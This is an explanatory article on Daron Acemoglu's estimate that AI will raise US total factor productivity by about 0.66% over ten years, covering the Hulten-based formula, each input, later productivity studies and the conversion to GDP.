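# Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and its estimate of a 0.66% productivity gain over ten years

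## What the estimate claims and the rule behind it

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimates that after ten years, artificial intelligence (AI) will have raised US total factor productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% compared with its level without AI. He converts this to about 0.064 percentage points of extra growth per year.

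Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when the same workers produce more with the same machines and buildings. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, can also grow because people work more or firms invest more. Acemoglu expects AI to bring some extra investment, so his GDP estimate is slightly larger, at roughly 1% over the decade. For scale, US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* At that pace, productivity grows 0.66% in about four months.

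Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper bound because he thinks his inputs tend to be generous. He then lowers it to 0.53% to allow for tasks that will be harder for AI to learn. Neither figure is a strict mathematical limit, since he gets about 0.9% with more favourable inputs.

The figures have changed once. An April 2024 draft of "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimated a gain of 0.71%, or 0.55% after allowing for harder tasks. The working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in May lowered these to 0.66% and 0.53%, and both figures stayed in the version that the journal *Economic Policy* put online by October 2024 and printed in 2025. The 0.66% is the 4.6% of the economy affected multiplied by an average cost saving of 14.4%. That saving is a 27% cut in labour costs multiplied by labour's share of all costs. If the 4.6% is the same in both versions, 0.71% requires a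 saving of 15.4%, so the input most likely to have changed is labour's share, from about 57% in April to about 53% in May.

### The forecasts Acemoglu was answering

Acemoglu was responding to much larger forecasts. In March 2023 the economist Jan Hatzius and three colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7% and add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. That would more than double productivity growth, which averaged only 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*. The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, gave a higher estimate in 2023: AI and other automation technologies together could add up to 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies. Acemoglu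 also cites a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh whose baseline has GDP growing by 100% in ten years.

Goldman's extra 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16% after a decade, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66%. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different measures and periods. Goldman's figure is for labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which rises with investment as well as with TFP, the measure Acemoglu uses. Its ten years also begin only after AI has come into widespread use, whereas Acemoglu's had already begun when he wrote. The bank later put dates to its forecast in Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, expecting no measurable effect on US GDP before 2027 and a boost to growth of 0.4 points by 2034. That is still several times Acemoglu's annual figure, but the gap is much smaller.

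### Tasks, and four ways AI can raise productivity

Acemoglu uses a model he developed in earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. Its basic unit is the task, a piece of work, such as drafting a letter, that either people or machines can do. A job is a bundle of tasks, and the economy combines the output of all tasks into a single final good. In this model, AI can raise productivity through four channels.

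The first channel is automation, in which AI takes over a task from a person and does it at lower cost. Acemoglu's examples are mid-level clerical work, text summary and data classification. In the second, which he calls task complementarity, people keep the task but do it better or faster because AI gives them better information or handles some of the smaller steps. The third is deepening of automation, in which AI improves a machine that already does the task, as when generative AI strengthens an automated IT security system. The fourth is new tasks that AI makes possible. Acemoglu also includes gains from reorganising production in this channel.

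The 0.66% estimate includes only the gains from automation and task complementarity. Acemoglu excludes the deepening of automation because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. He discusses new tasks separately. He also leaves out any transformation of science by AI, which he thinks is unlikely to produce large-scale gains within ten years.

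The calculation makes no distinction between automating a task and helping a worker do it, because both lower the cost of getting the task done, even though they affect the worker very differently. This is convenient, since the data Acemoglu uses on which tasks AI can affect do not separate the two.

### From the cost of a task to the productivity of the economy

Acemoglu calculates how much cheaper tasks raise the economy's productivity using a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result that statisticians and economists use to add up productivity across industries. The derivation takes only a few lines in the task model.

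Number the tasks from 1 to N. Let yᵢ be the output of task i and pᵢ its price. GDP is the sum of price times output over all tasks:

Y = Σ pᵢyᵢ

Task i uses xᵢ standard bundles of labour and capital, and each bundle produces Aᵢ units of the task, so output is yᵢ = Aᵢxᵢ. AI raises Aᵢ in some tasks. The total number of bundles in the economy stays fixed, because TFP measures how much the same inputs can produce.

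Start with a small change in the output of each task and value it at existing prices. Real GDP then changes by

dY = Σ pᵢ dyᵢ

Competition justifies using prices here. Firms buy each task's output until one more unit adds exactly as much to final production as it costs, so the price measures what the extra unit is worth.

The output of a task can change for two reasons. Each bundle may yield more, or bundles may move into the task or out of it. Writing the two separately gives

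dY = Σ pᵢxᵢ dAᵢ + Σ pᵢAᵢ dxᵢ

The second sum is the effect of reallocation, and it is zero. The term pᵢAᵢ is the value that one more bundle of inputs produces in task i. In a competitive market, that value equals the price of a bundle, w, in every task. If it were higher in one task, firms there would bid inputs away from the others until the gap closed. The second sum is therefore w times the total change in bundles across tasks, which is zero because the number of bundles is fixed.

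What remains is the first sum. Dividing it by Y, and writing sᵢ for the task's share of GDP, pᵢyᵢ/Y, gives

dY/Y = Σ sᵢ × (dAᵢ/Aᵢ)

With inputs fixed, the left-hand side is the gain in TFP. On the right, a task whose productivity rises by 1% needs about 1% less input for the same output, so dAᵢ/Aᵢ is also the saving in its cost. Tasks that AI does not touch add nothing. Grouping the others together leaves the rule:

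**TFP gain = GDP share of affected tasks × average overall cost saving**

"Overall" means the saving is a fraction of all the task's costs, including capital. The rule also applies to losses. In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), when a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending loses 10% of its productivity, total output falls by 2%.

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved the result for an economy in which industries also sell to one another. An industry's weight is then its total sales divided by GDP, and the weights can add up to more than one. Cheaper steel lowers the cost of machines, and cheaper machines lower the cost of whatever they make, so a gain early in the supply chain counts several times over. Acemoglu's tasks feed straight into the final good, so their weights add up to exactly one.

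### What the rule needs from markets

Hulten assumed competitive equilibrium and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). Under those conditions, the total does not depend on where the displaced clerks go, at least for a small change. The last hour of work was worth the same in every task before AI arrived, so moving a few hours between tasks gains almost nothing.

Real markets depart from this. When some firms charge well above cost, or a shortage of credit keeps promising firms small, an hour of work is worth more in some tasks than in others, and the reallocation term is no longer zero. The economy then gains more than the rule predicts if AI moves people to tasks where their work is worth more, and less if it moves them the other way. In the model in *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), Hulten's theorem also fails as soon as borrowing is costly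 in even one sector, and whether the true effect is larger or smaller than the theorem predicts depends on how much firms have borrowed. Readers therefore have no standard correction to apply to the 0.66%, and no general rule for whether it should be raised or lowered.

The rule also describes an economy that has finished adjusting. A firm that has bought an AI system but not yet changed how its staff work may have the costs without the savings, and we can't use the formula to work out how long that stage lasts.

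### What happens when the change is large

Hulten's theorem is derived for small changes, but AI enthusiasts expect a large one. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out what the theorem leaves out when changes are large. They begin by comparing Walmart with the electricity industry, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, an equal loss of productivity in either should do equal damage. Few people would expect that to hold for a large loss, because shoppers can go to another store, while most of the economy stops without power.

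The missing quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy replaces one task's output with another's. At an elasticity of 1, a task that becomes cheaper keeps the same share of total spending. Above 1, its share grows. Below 1, people buy only a little more of its output as the price falls, so its share shrinks and further improvements to it add less to overall productivity.

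Suppose the cost of a task worth 10% of GDP falls by half, so that its productivity doubles. Economists usually apply the theorem in logarithms, where doubling is a change of 69.3%. The estimated gain is a tenth of that, 6.9%, or 7.2% as an ordinary percentage. The exact gains below come from Baqaee and Farhi's formulas for a simple economy without trade between industries.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the cost halves | Gain if the cost falls to zero |
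|---|---|---|
| 0.5, workers cannot change task | 5.3% | 11% |
| 0.5, workers move freely | 6.1% | 23% |
| 1 | 7.2% | no limit |
| 2, workers move freely | 10.0% | no limit |

Acemoglu uses an elasticity of 0.5. If workers can move freely between tasks, the exact gain is 6.1%, about a point below the logarithmic rule's estimate. The rule is too high because it holds the task's share of spending at 10%, while the share falls to 7.3%. Even if the task's cost fell to zero, the gain would reach only about 23%, because the other 90% of the economy would limit output. Roughly half of that gain would come from having as much of the task's output as anyone can use, and the rest from moving its workers to other tasks, which would increase the inputs there by a ninth.

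Baqaee and Farhi's general result has the same pattern. The theorem overstates gains and understates losses when tasks or industries complement one another (an elasticity below 1), and does the reverse when they are easy to substitute. It is exact at an elasticity of 1. The error grows with the square of the change, so it is negligible for small improvements and serious for big ones. In their estimates, correcting for this error raises the damage that the oil shocks of the 1970s did to world output from 0.23% to 0.61%. It also takes 20 percentage points off the growth of US TFP between 1948 and 2014, because spending shifted towards industries whose productivity grew slowly.

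Whether AI-affected tasks behave like complements is an empirical question. Baqaee and Farhi note that elasticities of substitution between industries tend to be low, while customers switch easily between firms within an industry. A gain confined to a few firms can therefore spread further than the rule implies, as customers move to them. Nearly every business needs some bookkeeping, so a task like that looks more like an industry than a firm, and a low elasticity seems the safer assumption.

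None of this makes 0.66% an overestimate, because Acemoglu multiplies the share of GDP by the plain percentage saving instead of using logarithms. For the task that makes up 10% of GDP and halves in cost, that gives 10% × 50% = 5%, which is less than the exact 6.1%. The plain product is what the economy would save if it kept making the same things in the same proportions, and any useful adjustment would add to that saving. The estimate can still be too high if the workers whom AI displaces find no other work.

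The choice of formula hardly matters for inputs as small as Acemoglu's. With 4.6% of GDP affected and a saving of 14.4%, multiplying the two gives 0.66%, the exact gain at an elasticity of 0.5 is 0.69%, and the logarithmic rule gives 0.72%. A much larger estimate has to come from a larger share of tasks, larger savings on each, or the channels that Acemoglu leaves out.

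## Choosing the inputs and computing 0.66%

Acemoglu builds each of the rule's two numbers, the affected share of GDP and the overall cost saving, from two inputs:

**TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs**

Labour's share comes from industry statistics. The other three inputs come from studies published in 2023 and 2024, none of which was designed to forecast TFP.

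### Exposed share: 20%

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked how much American work could be done faster with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They took 19,265 task descriptions covering 1,016 occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do at work. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every task, and human annotators rated some of the tasks and a shorter list of general work activities.

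In their main measure, a task is exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software built on it, could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Translating a text is exposed, but repairing factory equipment is not, because most of the work is manual. A language model alone could halve the time for 14% of tasks by GPT-4's ratings and 15% by human ratings. Extra software would raise these shares to 56% and 47%.

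Acemoglu uses a more detailed index from the same project, also coded with GPT-4's help, which estimates how much of each task AI could do. He scores a task as zero if AI could do half of it or less, combines the tasks into occupations, and weights each occupation by its share of US wages. This gives 20%. He weights by wages because the rule uses the value of the affected work, and a simple count of tasks would give a surgeon's hour the same weight as a cashier's. The cutoff lowers the result because a task in which AI could do 40% of the work adds nothing, even if the saving is real.

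The main weakness is that GPT-4 judged the tasks from short descriptions, without attempting them. It agreed with the human raters about 82% of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, but only about 66% of the time when they also had to decide whether a language model would be enough or extra software was necessary. The human ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the annotators knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were judging. Eloundou and colleagues also found that GPT-4's answers changed with the wording of the instructions.

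Eloundou and colleagues also do not predict when firms will adopt the technology, so Acemoglu added the ten-year horizon. Their instructions for rating exposure described a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Those limits disappeared long ago, so the same exercise today would probably find more exposed work.

### Profitable share: 23%

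Even if AI can do a task, a firm will not use it when it costs more than it saves. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated when AI would be worth the cost, but only for computer vision, which is software that interprets images. Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of the job, so a camera system that took over the checking would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and run.

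They repeated this comparison for 420 visual tasks across US businesses. Workers who knew the jobs said how accurate a system would have to be, and the researchers estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy and running the system for five years. Using figures from a single earlier project, they put engineering alone at $1.77 million at the start and about $243,000 a year afterwards. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and firms could profitably automate 23% of that.

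The 23% reflects costs at the time of the study, based on wages from 2022 and cloud computing prices from 2023, but Acemoglu uses it as a forecast for ten years ahead. Svanberg and colleagues simulated future years separately. They found that half of the visual work becomes worth automating by 2026 if the cost of a system halves every year, but that the share is still below half in 2042 if the cost falls by 10% a year. Any fall in costs makes 23% too low for the end of the decade, but how much too low depends on how fast costs fall, which nobody knows well.

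The result also depends on each firm building its own system. If one system could do a given task for the whole country, 88% of the visual work would already be worth automating at the same costs. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would happen soon, because vendors would have to win over thousands of firms, and a system trained to find broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound scans.

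Those doubts apply less to language models. OpenAI built ChatGPT once and sells it to everyone, so a five-person bakery can use it without hiring an engineer. Svanberg and colleagues note that language skills carry over between settings much better than vision does, and that firms already have plenty of text to train on. But the researchers expected many uses to need extra training on a firm's own information. Their cheapest case for a single firm, which assumes free data, free computing and a small engineering team, may be a closer match for a chatbot. In that case, the profitable share rises to 49%. So 23% is probably too low for generative AI, and it is the easiest of the four inputs to challenge.

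A second mismatch is that Svanberg and colleagues counted only systems good enough to replace the person doing the task, while the savings in the next input come mostly from people who kept the task and did it faster. Four of the same researchers later coauthored *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which allows for this by letting firms choose how much of a task to automate. Because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the rest, it is often cheapest to have AI do part of the work and a person do the remainder. The paper found that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks.

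The 11% may not measure the same thing as the earlier figure, which is about twice as large. If the 11% counts only the work that AI takes over, as the description suggests, it should be compared with 23% × 27%, or 6.2%, the share of exposed labour cost saved under Acemoglu's inputs. The newer estimate would then be higher, at least before subtracting the cost of the AI.

### Labour cost saving: 27%

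The 27% is the plain average of two results, 40% and 14%.

The 40% comes from *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, consultants and managers, and gave each two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. Professionals from the same occupations, who did not know which group had written each text, graded the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher. Acemoglu does not use this gain in quality in his calculation.

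Most participants who used ChatGPT handed in its text with little or no editing. That worked because the tasks needed clear, general prose and no knowledge of a particular company, and because nobody checked the facts. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in real jobs for these reasons. But a fifth of the group with access chose not to use ChatGPT, and some of the control group did use it, so the effect on people who used it was larger than 40%.

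The 14% comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,179 customer support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company did not choose at random who got the tool first, so the economists compared each agent's results before and after, using colleagues who did not yet have it to account for other changes. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, the sample is 5,172 agents and the gain is 15%.

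The gain averaged 15%, but the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled gained nothing and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Only part of the gain came from shorter chats. In a late draft of the journal version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the average chat shortened by 8.5%, from 43 minutes to about 39, and that agents handled more chats at once.

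Acemoglu left a third experiment out of the average. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Those with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average and the others in 161, a reduction of 55.8%. Acemoglu thought a gain this large was less likely to apply broadly. The experiment's design supports this view, because everyone wrote the same small program from scratch, only 35 people in each group finished, and the margin of error runs from 21% to 89%. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) also supports it, finding that every later study of a broader group of programmers produced a smaller gain.

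The three experiments report different quantities, either the time saved per task or the increase in output per hour. If a task takes 40% less time, a worker finishes 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as many tasks per hour, an increase of 67%. An agent who resolves 14% more problems per hour spends 1/1.14 as long on each, which is 12.3% less time.

| Experiment | Time saved per task | Extra output per hour |
|---|---|---|
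| Noy and Zhang, writing | 40% | 67% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support (2023 figure) | 12.3% | 14% |
| Peng and colleagues, programming | 55.8% | 126% |

The formula uses the fall in cost, which is the time saved. Acemoglu instead averaged a 40% time saving with a 14% increase in output per hour. Using time saved for both gives an average of 26.1% and lowers the estimated TFP gain only slightly, from 0.66% to 0.64%.

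Giving the two studies equal weight affects the result much more. Nothing suggests that the affected work is half like writing press releases and half like customer support. The TFP gain would be 0.30% if all of it resembled the support work and 0.98% if all of it resembled the writing tasks. Both studies also measure only workers' time, not what employers pay for the AI, so the 27% is slightly too high.

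### Labour's share and the product

AI that saves a worker's time does nothing to the cost of the office or the computer. Acemoglu therefore multiplies the labour cost saving by labour's share of costs, which he calculates from industry data as 0.535. The whole estimate is then:

- Share of the economy affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
- Overall cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- TFP gain: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

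The 4.6% is a share of wages. If wages make up 53.5% of GDP, the affected labour is worth about 2.5% of GDP, and saving 27% of that gives the same 0.66%, however much equipment each task uses. This mostly answers the objection that labour's share should be higher for office work because an email needs less equipment than the average product.

Spread over ten years, 0.66% is about 0.066 percentage points a year. Acemoglu gives 0.064 in both the working paper and the journal version. The slip is too small to affect any of his conclusions.

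He also tests how much the result depends on the inputs by changing one at a time. Adding the programming experiment to the average raises the gain to 0.89%. Allowing for cheaper graphics chips, which do most of AI's computing, raises the profitable share to 30% and the gain to about 0.9%. Making both changes at once gives about 1.2%.

Assuming cheaper chips is only a mild test of the estimate, because in the computer vision study the price of computing had little effect on which tasks were worth automating. Engineering, data and the accuracy required mattered more. The last two rows below show the formula's results with that study's alternatives.

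| Change to the inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Programming experiment added to the average | 0.89% |
| Profitable share of 30% | about 0.9% |
| Both of these changes | 1.2% |
| Profitable share of 49% (cheapest system, one firm) | 1.4% |
| Profitable share of 88% (one system for the whole country) | 2.5% |

Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound mainly because the experiments tested work that suits AI unusually well, so he expects smaller savings elsewhere. The exposed share already includes software that nobody had built when GPT-4 rated the tasks. These are good reasons to think that those two inputs are too high, but they don't apply to the profitable share. That share describes custom-built vision systems at 2023 prices, and correcting it could more than double the result.

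### Later measurements of time saved

The experiments behind the 27% used early tools. ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 in early 2023, and the support company first tried its assistant in 2020. The newer evidence comes mostly from programming, which Acemoglu left out of his average.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster. A saving of 21% across all affected work would lower the TFP gain to 0.52%.

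A trial from early 2025 suggested an even lower labour cost saving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to pick 246 jobs from their own to-do lists, and decided at random which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) puts the slowdown from AI at 20%. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. Taken literally, the result would make the labour cost saving negative, but a firm that noticed such a loss would stop using the tool, so zero is a more sensible floor.

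METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were probably the ones whom AI helps most, so the measured gain is likely to be too small. A blogger who writes as TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on jobs that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. Even that last figure is slightly below 27%. METR nevertheless concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models speed programmers up materially, though the trial cannot show by how much.

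Companies that build AI may be seeing much larger savings. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the code that engineers contributed to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had a language model estimate how long each piece would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one person's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours of work. If that person worked an eight-hour day, AI saved at least two thirds of the time. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

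An organisation does not always speed up when its workers do. The review *Vibe Coding* cites a large 2024 industry survey in which programmers widely reported personal gains while their organisations delivered software more slowly and less reliably. Time saved on a task can be lost to fixing problems later or waiting for someone to check the work, which a trial that times single tasks will miss.

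In programming, the measured saving for experts was around zero or negative in early 2025. It has risen since, but nobody has measured well by how much. The size of this saving matters to Acemoglu's total. Peng and colleagues put US wages in computer and mathematical occupations at $464.8 billion in 2021, or about 2% of GDP, while Acemoglu's inputs imply that all the labour AI affects is worth about 2.5% of GDP. People in these occupations do much besides writing code, but if AI cut the labour cost of all their work by 30%, it would add about 0.6% to TFP, nearly as much as he expects from the whole economy.

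## Adjusting for hard tasks, converting to GDP, and what is left out

Acemoglu lowers his estimate from 0.66% to 0.53% by assuming that AI saves less on the harder tasks it affects than the 27% he takes from studies of writing and customer support.

### Easy and hard tasks

A task is easy to learn if people can readily tell whether it has succeeded and a simple method works. Boiling an egg is easy to learn because anyone can see whether the egg is done, and the result depends almost entirely on how long it stays in the water. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because the cause may lie in the patient's job, home or medical history, or in a rare disease. The doctor may also never find out whether the diagnosis was right, since the cough may clear up by itself or the patient may go elsewhere.

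AI learns easy and hard tasks differently. When success is easy to observe, developers can train a model on results, and it can become better than the people whose work it first learned from. If nobody records results, the model has to learn from what people did in similar cases. Acemoglu expects it then to perform about as well as the average person, so the savings are smaller. A summary by MIT's business school says gains on hard tasks will probably be more limited "at least at first".

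The exposed share contains 4,089 tasks. Acemoglu and his research assistant, Can Yeşildere, who did the hand coding, sorted them in four steps:

1. They classified the main verb in each task description. "Compute", "draft" and "transcribe" counted as easy, "advise", "diagnose" and "testify" as hard, and "analyse" and "inspect" as uncertain.
2. They classified the 332 broader work activities to which O*NET assigns its tasks. Maintaining financial records counted as easy, and monitoring people's health as hard.
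3. A statistical program grouped the descriptions into 100 topics by the words that tend to occur together. This helps to separate an audit report from a letter of recommendation, since both are "writing".
4. Yeşildere labelled 500 randomly chosen tasks as easy or hard. A machine-learning model learned to predict his labels from the verbs, activities and topics, and then gave every task a probability of being easy.

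The model gave maintaining equipment service records a 98% probability of being easy, and interviewing credit card applicants about 10%. Weighted by wages, 72.6% of the exposed work counted as easy. The method applies one person's judgement consistently to thousands of tasks, but it can't correct that judgement. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, evaluating whether a project is feasible counts as easy, while evaluating the accuracy of data counts as hard. Acemoglu himself thinks the model's 67% probability for writing climate research papers was too high.

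### The 7% assumption

No experiment had measured the saving on hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumes a labour cost saving of 7%, half the customer support figure. He reasons that savings shrink as work gets harder, from 56% in the programming experiment to 40% in writing and 14% in customer support, and that most hard tasks are harder than customer support.

Multiplying by labour's share of costs turns 27% and 7% into overall cost savings of 14.4% and 3.7%. Easy tasks make up 72.6% of the affected 4.6% of GDP, or 3.3%, and hard tasks make up the other 1.3%:

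**TFP gain = 0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053, or 0.53%**

The basis for the 7% is weak. The support study differed from the other two in more than difficulty, because it followed real employees over months while the others timed people on short assigned tasks. Support work is also fairly easy by Acemoglu's own definition, since a company can see whether it solved a customer's problem, and "resolve" is on his list of easy verbs. If support work is easy, the 14% saving is a poor guide to savings on hard tasks.

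The choice has little effect on the total, however, because hard tasks are such a small part of the affected work. Only the saving on hard tasks varies in the table.

| Labour cost saving on hard tasks | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.48% |
| 7% (Acemoglu's assumption) | 0.53% |
| 14% | 0.58% |
| 27% (same as easy tasks) | 0.66% |
| 40% | 0.75% |

### Diagnosis as a test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) compares AI with doctors on diagnosis, Acemoglu's own example of a hard task. It uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turned into exercises in which a doctor or an AI system asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Scores cover both accuracy and the estimated cost of the tests.

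According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's diagnostic system got 83% of these cases right, compared with 36% for generalist doctors with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

These results count against Acemoglu's claim that AI will tend towards average human performance on hard tasks. They don't settle it, because every case in the exercise had a known answer to check the diagnosis against, and many patients with a cough never get a definite answer. The doctors were also generalists, whereas a hospital would normally bring in specialists for cases this difficult.

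The formula also counts only the fall in cost, so it leaves out what patients gain from more accurate diagnosis. If a doctor still has to question and examine the patient and check the AI's conclusion, the appointment may take as long as before, even though the diagnosis is more accurate.

Microsoft's diagnostic system may save money on tests. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the system chose tests with lower estimated costs than the doctors did. This was in a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study, which could measure savings in practice.

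Even if AI proves as useful for hard tasks as for easy ones, the estimate only goes back up to 0.66%. Strong results in medicine would matter more if they showed that AI can do work Acemoglu left out of the exposed share.

### From productivity to GDP

When productivity rises, new equipment and buildings earn more, so firms invest more. GDP therefore grows by more than TFP:

**GDP gain = TFP gain + capital's share × growth of the capital stock**

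Capital's share of income in US private business is 0.43. In his simpler calculation, Acemoglu has capital grow at the same rate as GDP. If g is the GDP gain, then g = TFP gain + 0.43g, which rearranges to

**GDP gain = TFP gain / (1 − 0.43)**

This multiplies the TFP gain by about 1.75, so 0.66% becomes 1.16% and 0.53% becomes 0.93%. Acemoglu thinks a modest rise in investment is reasonable because businesses that use generative AI do not seem to need much new equipment. This reasoning excludes AI companies' spending on data centres.

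Acemoglu also runs a fuller model from his earlier work with Restrepo, in which investment responds as strongly as it did to previous waves of automation. GDP then rises by 1.56%, or 1.4% after allowing for hard tasks. By the equation above, a 1.56% rise requires the capital stock to grow by about 2.1%, nearly twice as much as in the simpler case. The model assumes that all this investment happens within ten years and that investors do not require higher returns to finance it.

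The larger GDP figures overstate how much better off people would be. US GDP was about $28 trillion when Acemoglu wrote, so a gain of 1.16% is worth about $325 billion a year. About $185 billion of this is the TFP gain. The other $140 billion comes from additional capital, which people have to give up some consumption to build. If they were already saving about the right amount, the later benefit of a little more investment roughly equals what they gave up for it. Acemoglu therefore treats the TFP gain as the better measure of welfare.

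### Wages and harmful new tasks

Acemoglu also uses the fuller model to estimate who gains. Without the adjustment for hard tasks, average wages rise by about 1.0% over the decade and GDP by 1.56%, so capital's share of national income rises by about 0.31 percentage points. Wages rise by 0.6% for workers with a bachelor's degree and by 1.6% for those who did not finish high school, but he expects small losses for women with little education, especially white women born in the US. He finds only a slight increase in overall wage inequality, because AI affects education groups much more evenly than earlier automation did. These results assume that AI automates all the affected work, because he has no data on which workers it would help instead.

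In a separate calculation, Acemoglu considers new activities that make money but do harm, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. He suggests that they could add 2% to GDP while reducing welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of GDP.

Acemoglu takes the harm per dollar from an experiment in which the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. On average, users wanted $53 to give up one of the platforms for a month while everyone else stayed on it. But they would have paid $19 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Acemoglu assumes that the platforms could collect the full $53, so each dollar of revenue comes with a loss of 19/53 of a dollar, or about 36 cents. He puts social media, digital advertising and spending on cyberattacks and defence at 2% of GDP, so the loss is 2% × 0.36, or 0.72% of GDP.

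Readers can learn little about AI from this exercise. The 2% is mostly the existing revenue of companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook. For the figure to apply to AI, AI would have to create a harmful industry as large as their present businesses. Acemoglu also divides the two companies' worldwide revenue by US GDP, and he applies what students think of two social media apps to Google search, which many people would pay to keep. Some of his other choices understate the harm, such as leaving out people who don't use the apps but would pay to be rid of them. He calls the exercise very speculative, and it doesn't affect the 0.66% or the 0.53%.

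### The costs of adopting AI

Some factors that the estimate leaves out would lower it. Acemoglu cites earlier research showing that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and many of the exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to adopt AI slowly. Firms also need time to reorganise their work, and he cites a prediction from a 1997 paper that productivity would stay flat for at least 20 years while firms adjusted to digital technology. He does not lower the estimate for either problem, which is another reason he calls 0.66% an upper bound.

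Acemoglu leaves out useful new tasks, improvements to existing machines and faster science. Calling his estimate an upper bound on AI's whole effect also requires that these add little.

### Useful new tasks

Acemoglu agrees that new tasks and products were important to the gains from electricity and the internet. He leaves similar gains from AI out of his estimate partly because nobody has good data on them. He also argues that the technology industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and that better uses may need new institutions and regulation. He thinks that with a different focus, AI could give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information when they need it, and the gains could be much bigger.

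The lack of data is a good reason to leave new tasks out of the calculation, but it does not show that their effect is small. It is also odd that the paper estimates the effect of harmful new tasks, using evidence as thin as the TikTok experiment, but not the effect of useful ones. The argument about the industry's priorities is stronger, although companies often use a technology in ways its makers did not plan.

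However, new tasks do not necessarily raise output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that when tasks complement one another, an extra task can become another bottleneck. In their model, inventions provide better ways to do old tasks rather than adding new ones, as the tractor did for tilling soil. On this view, much of what looks like new work would appear in Acemoglu's formula as lower costs, if someone measured the savings.

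### Machines that keep improving

Eloundou and colleagues found that work exposed to language models tends to be less exposed to robots, which gives some support to Acemoglu's reason for leaving out the deepening of automation. But he applies his estimate to all of AI, and other kinds of AI improve existing machines. Neural networks, the technique behind chatbots, also guide industrial robots and help banks' computers detect fraudulent payments.

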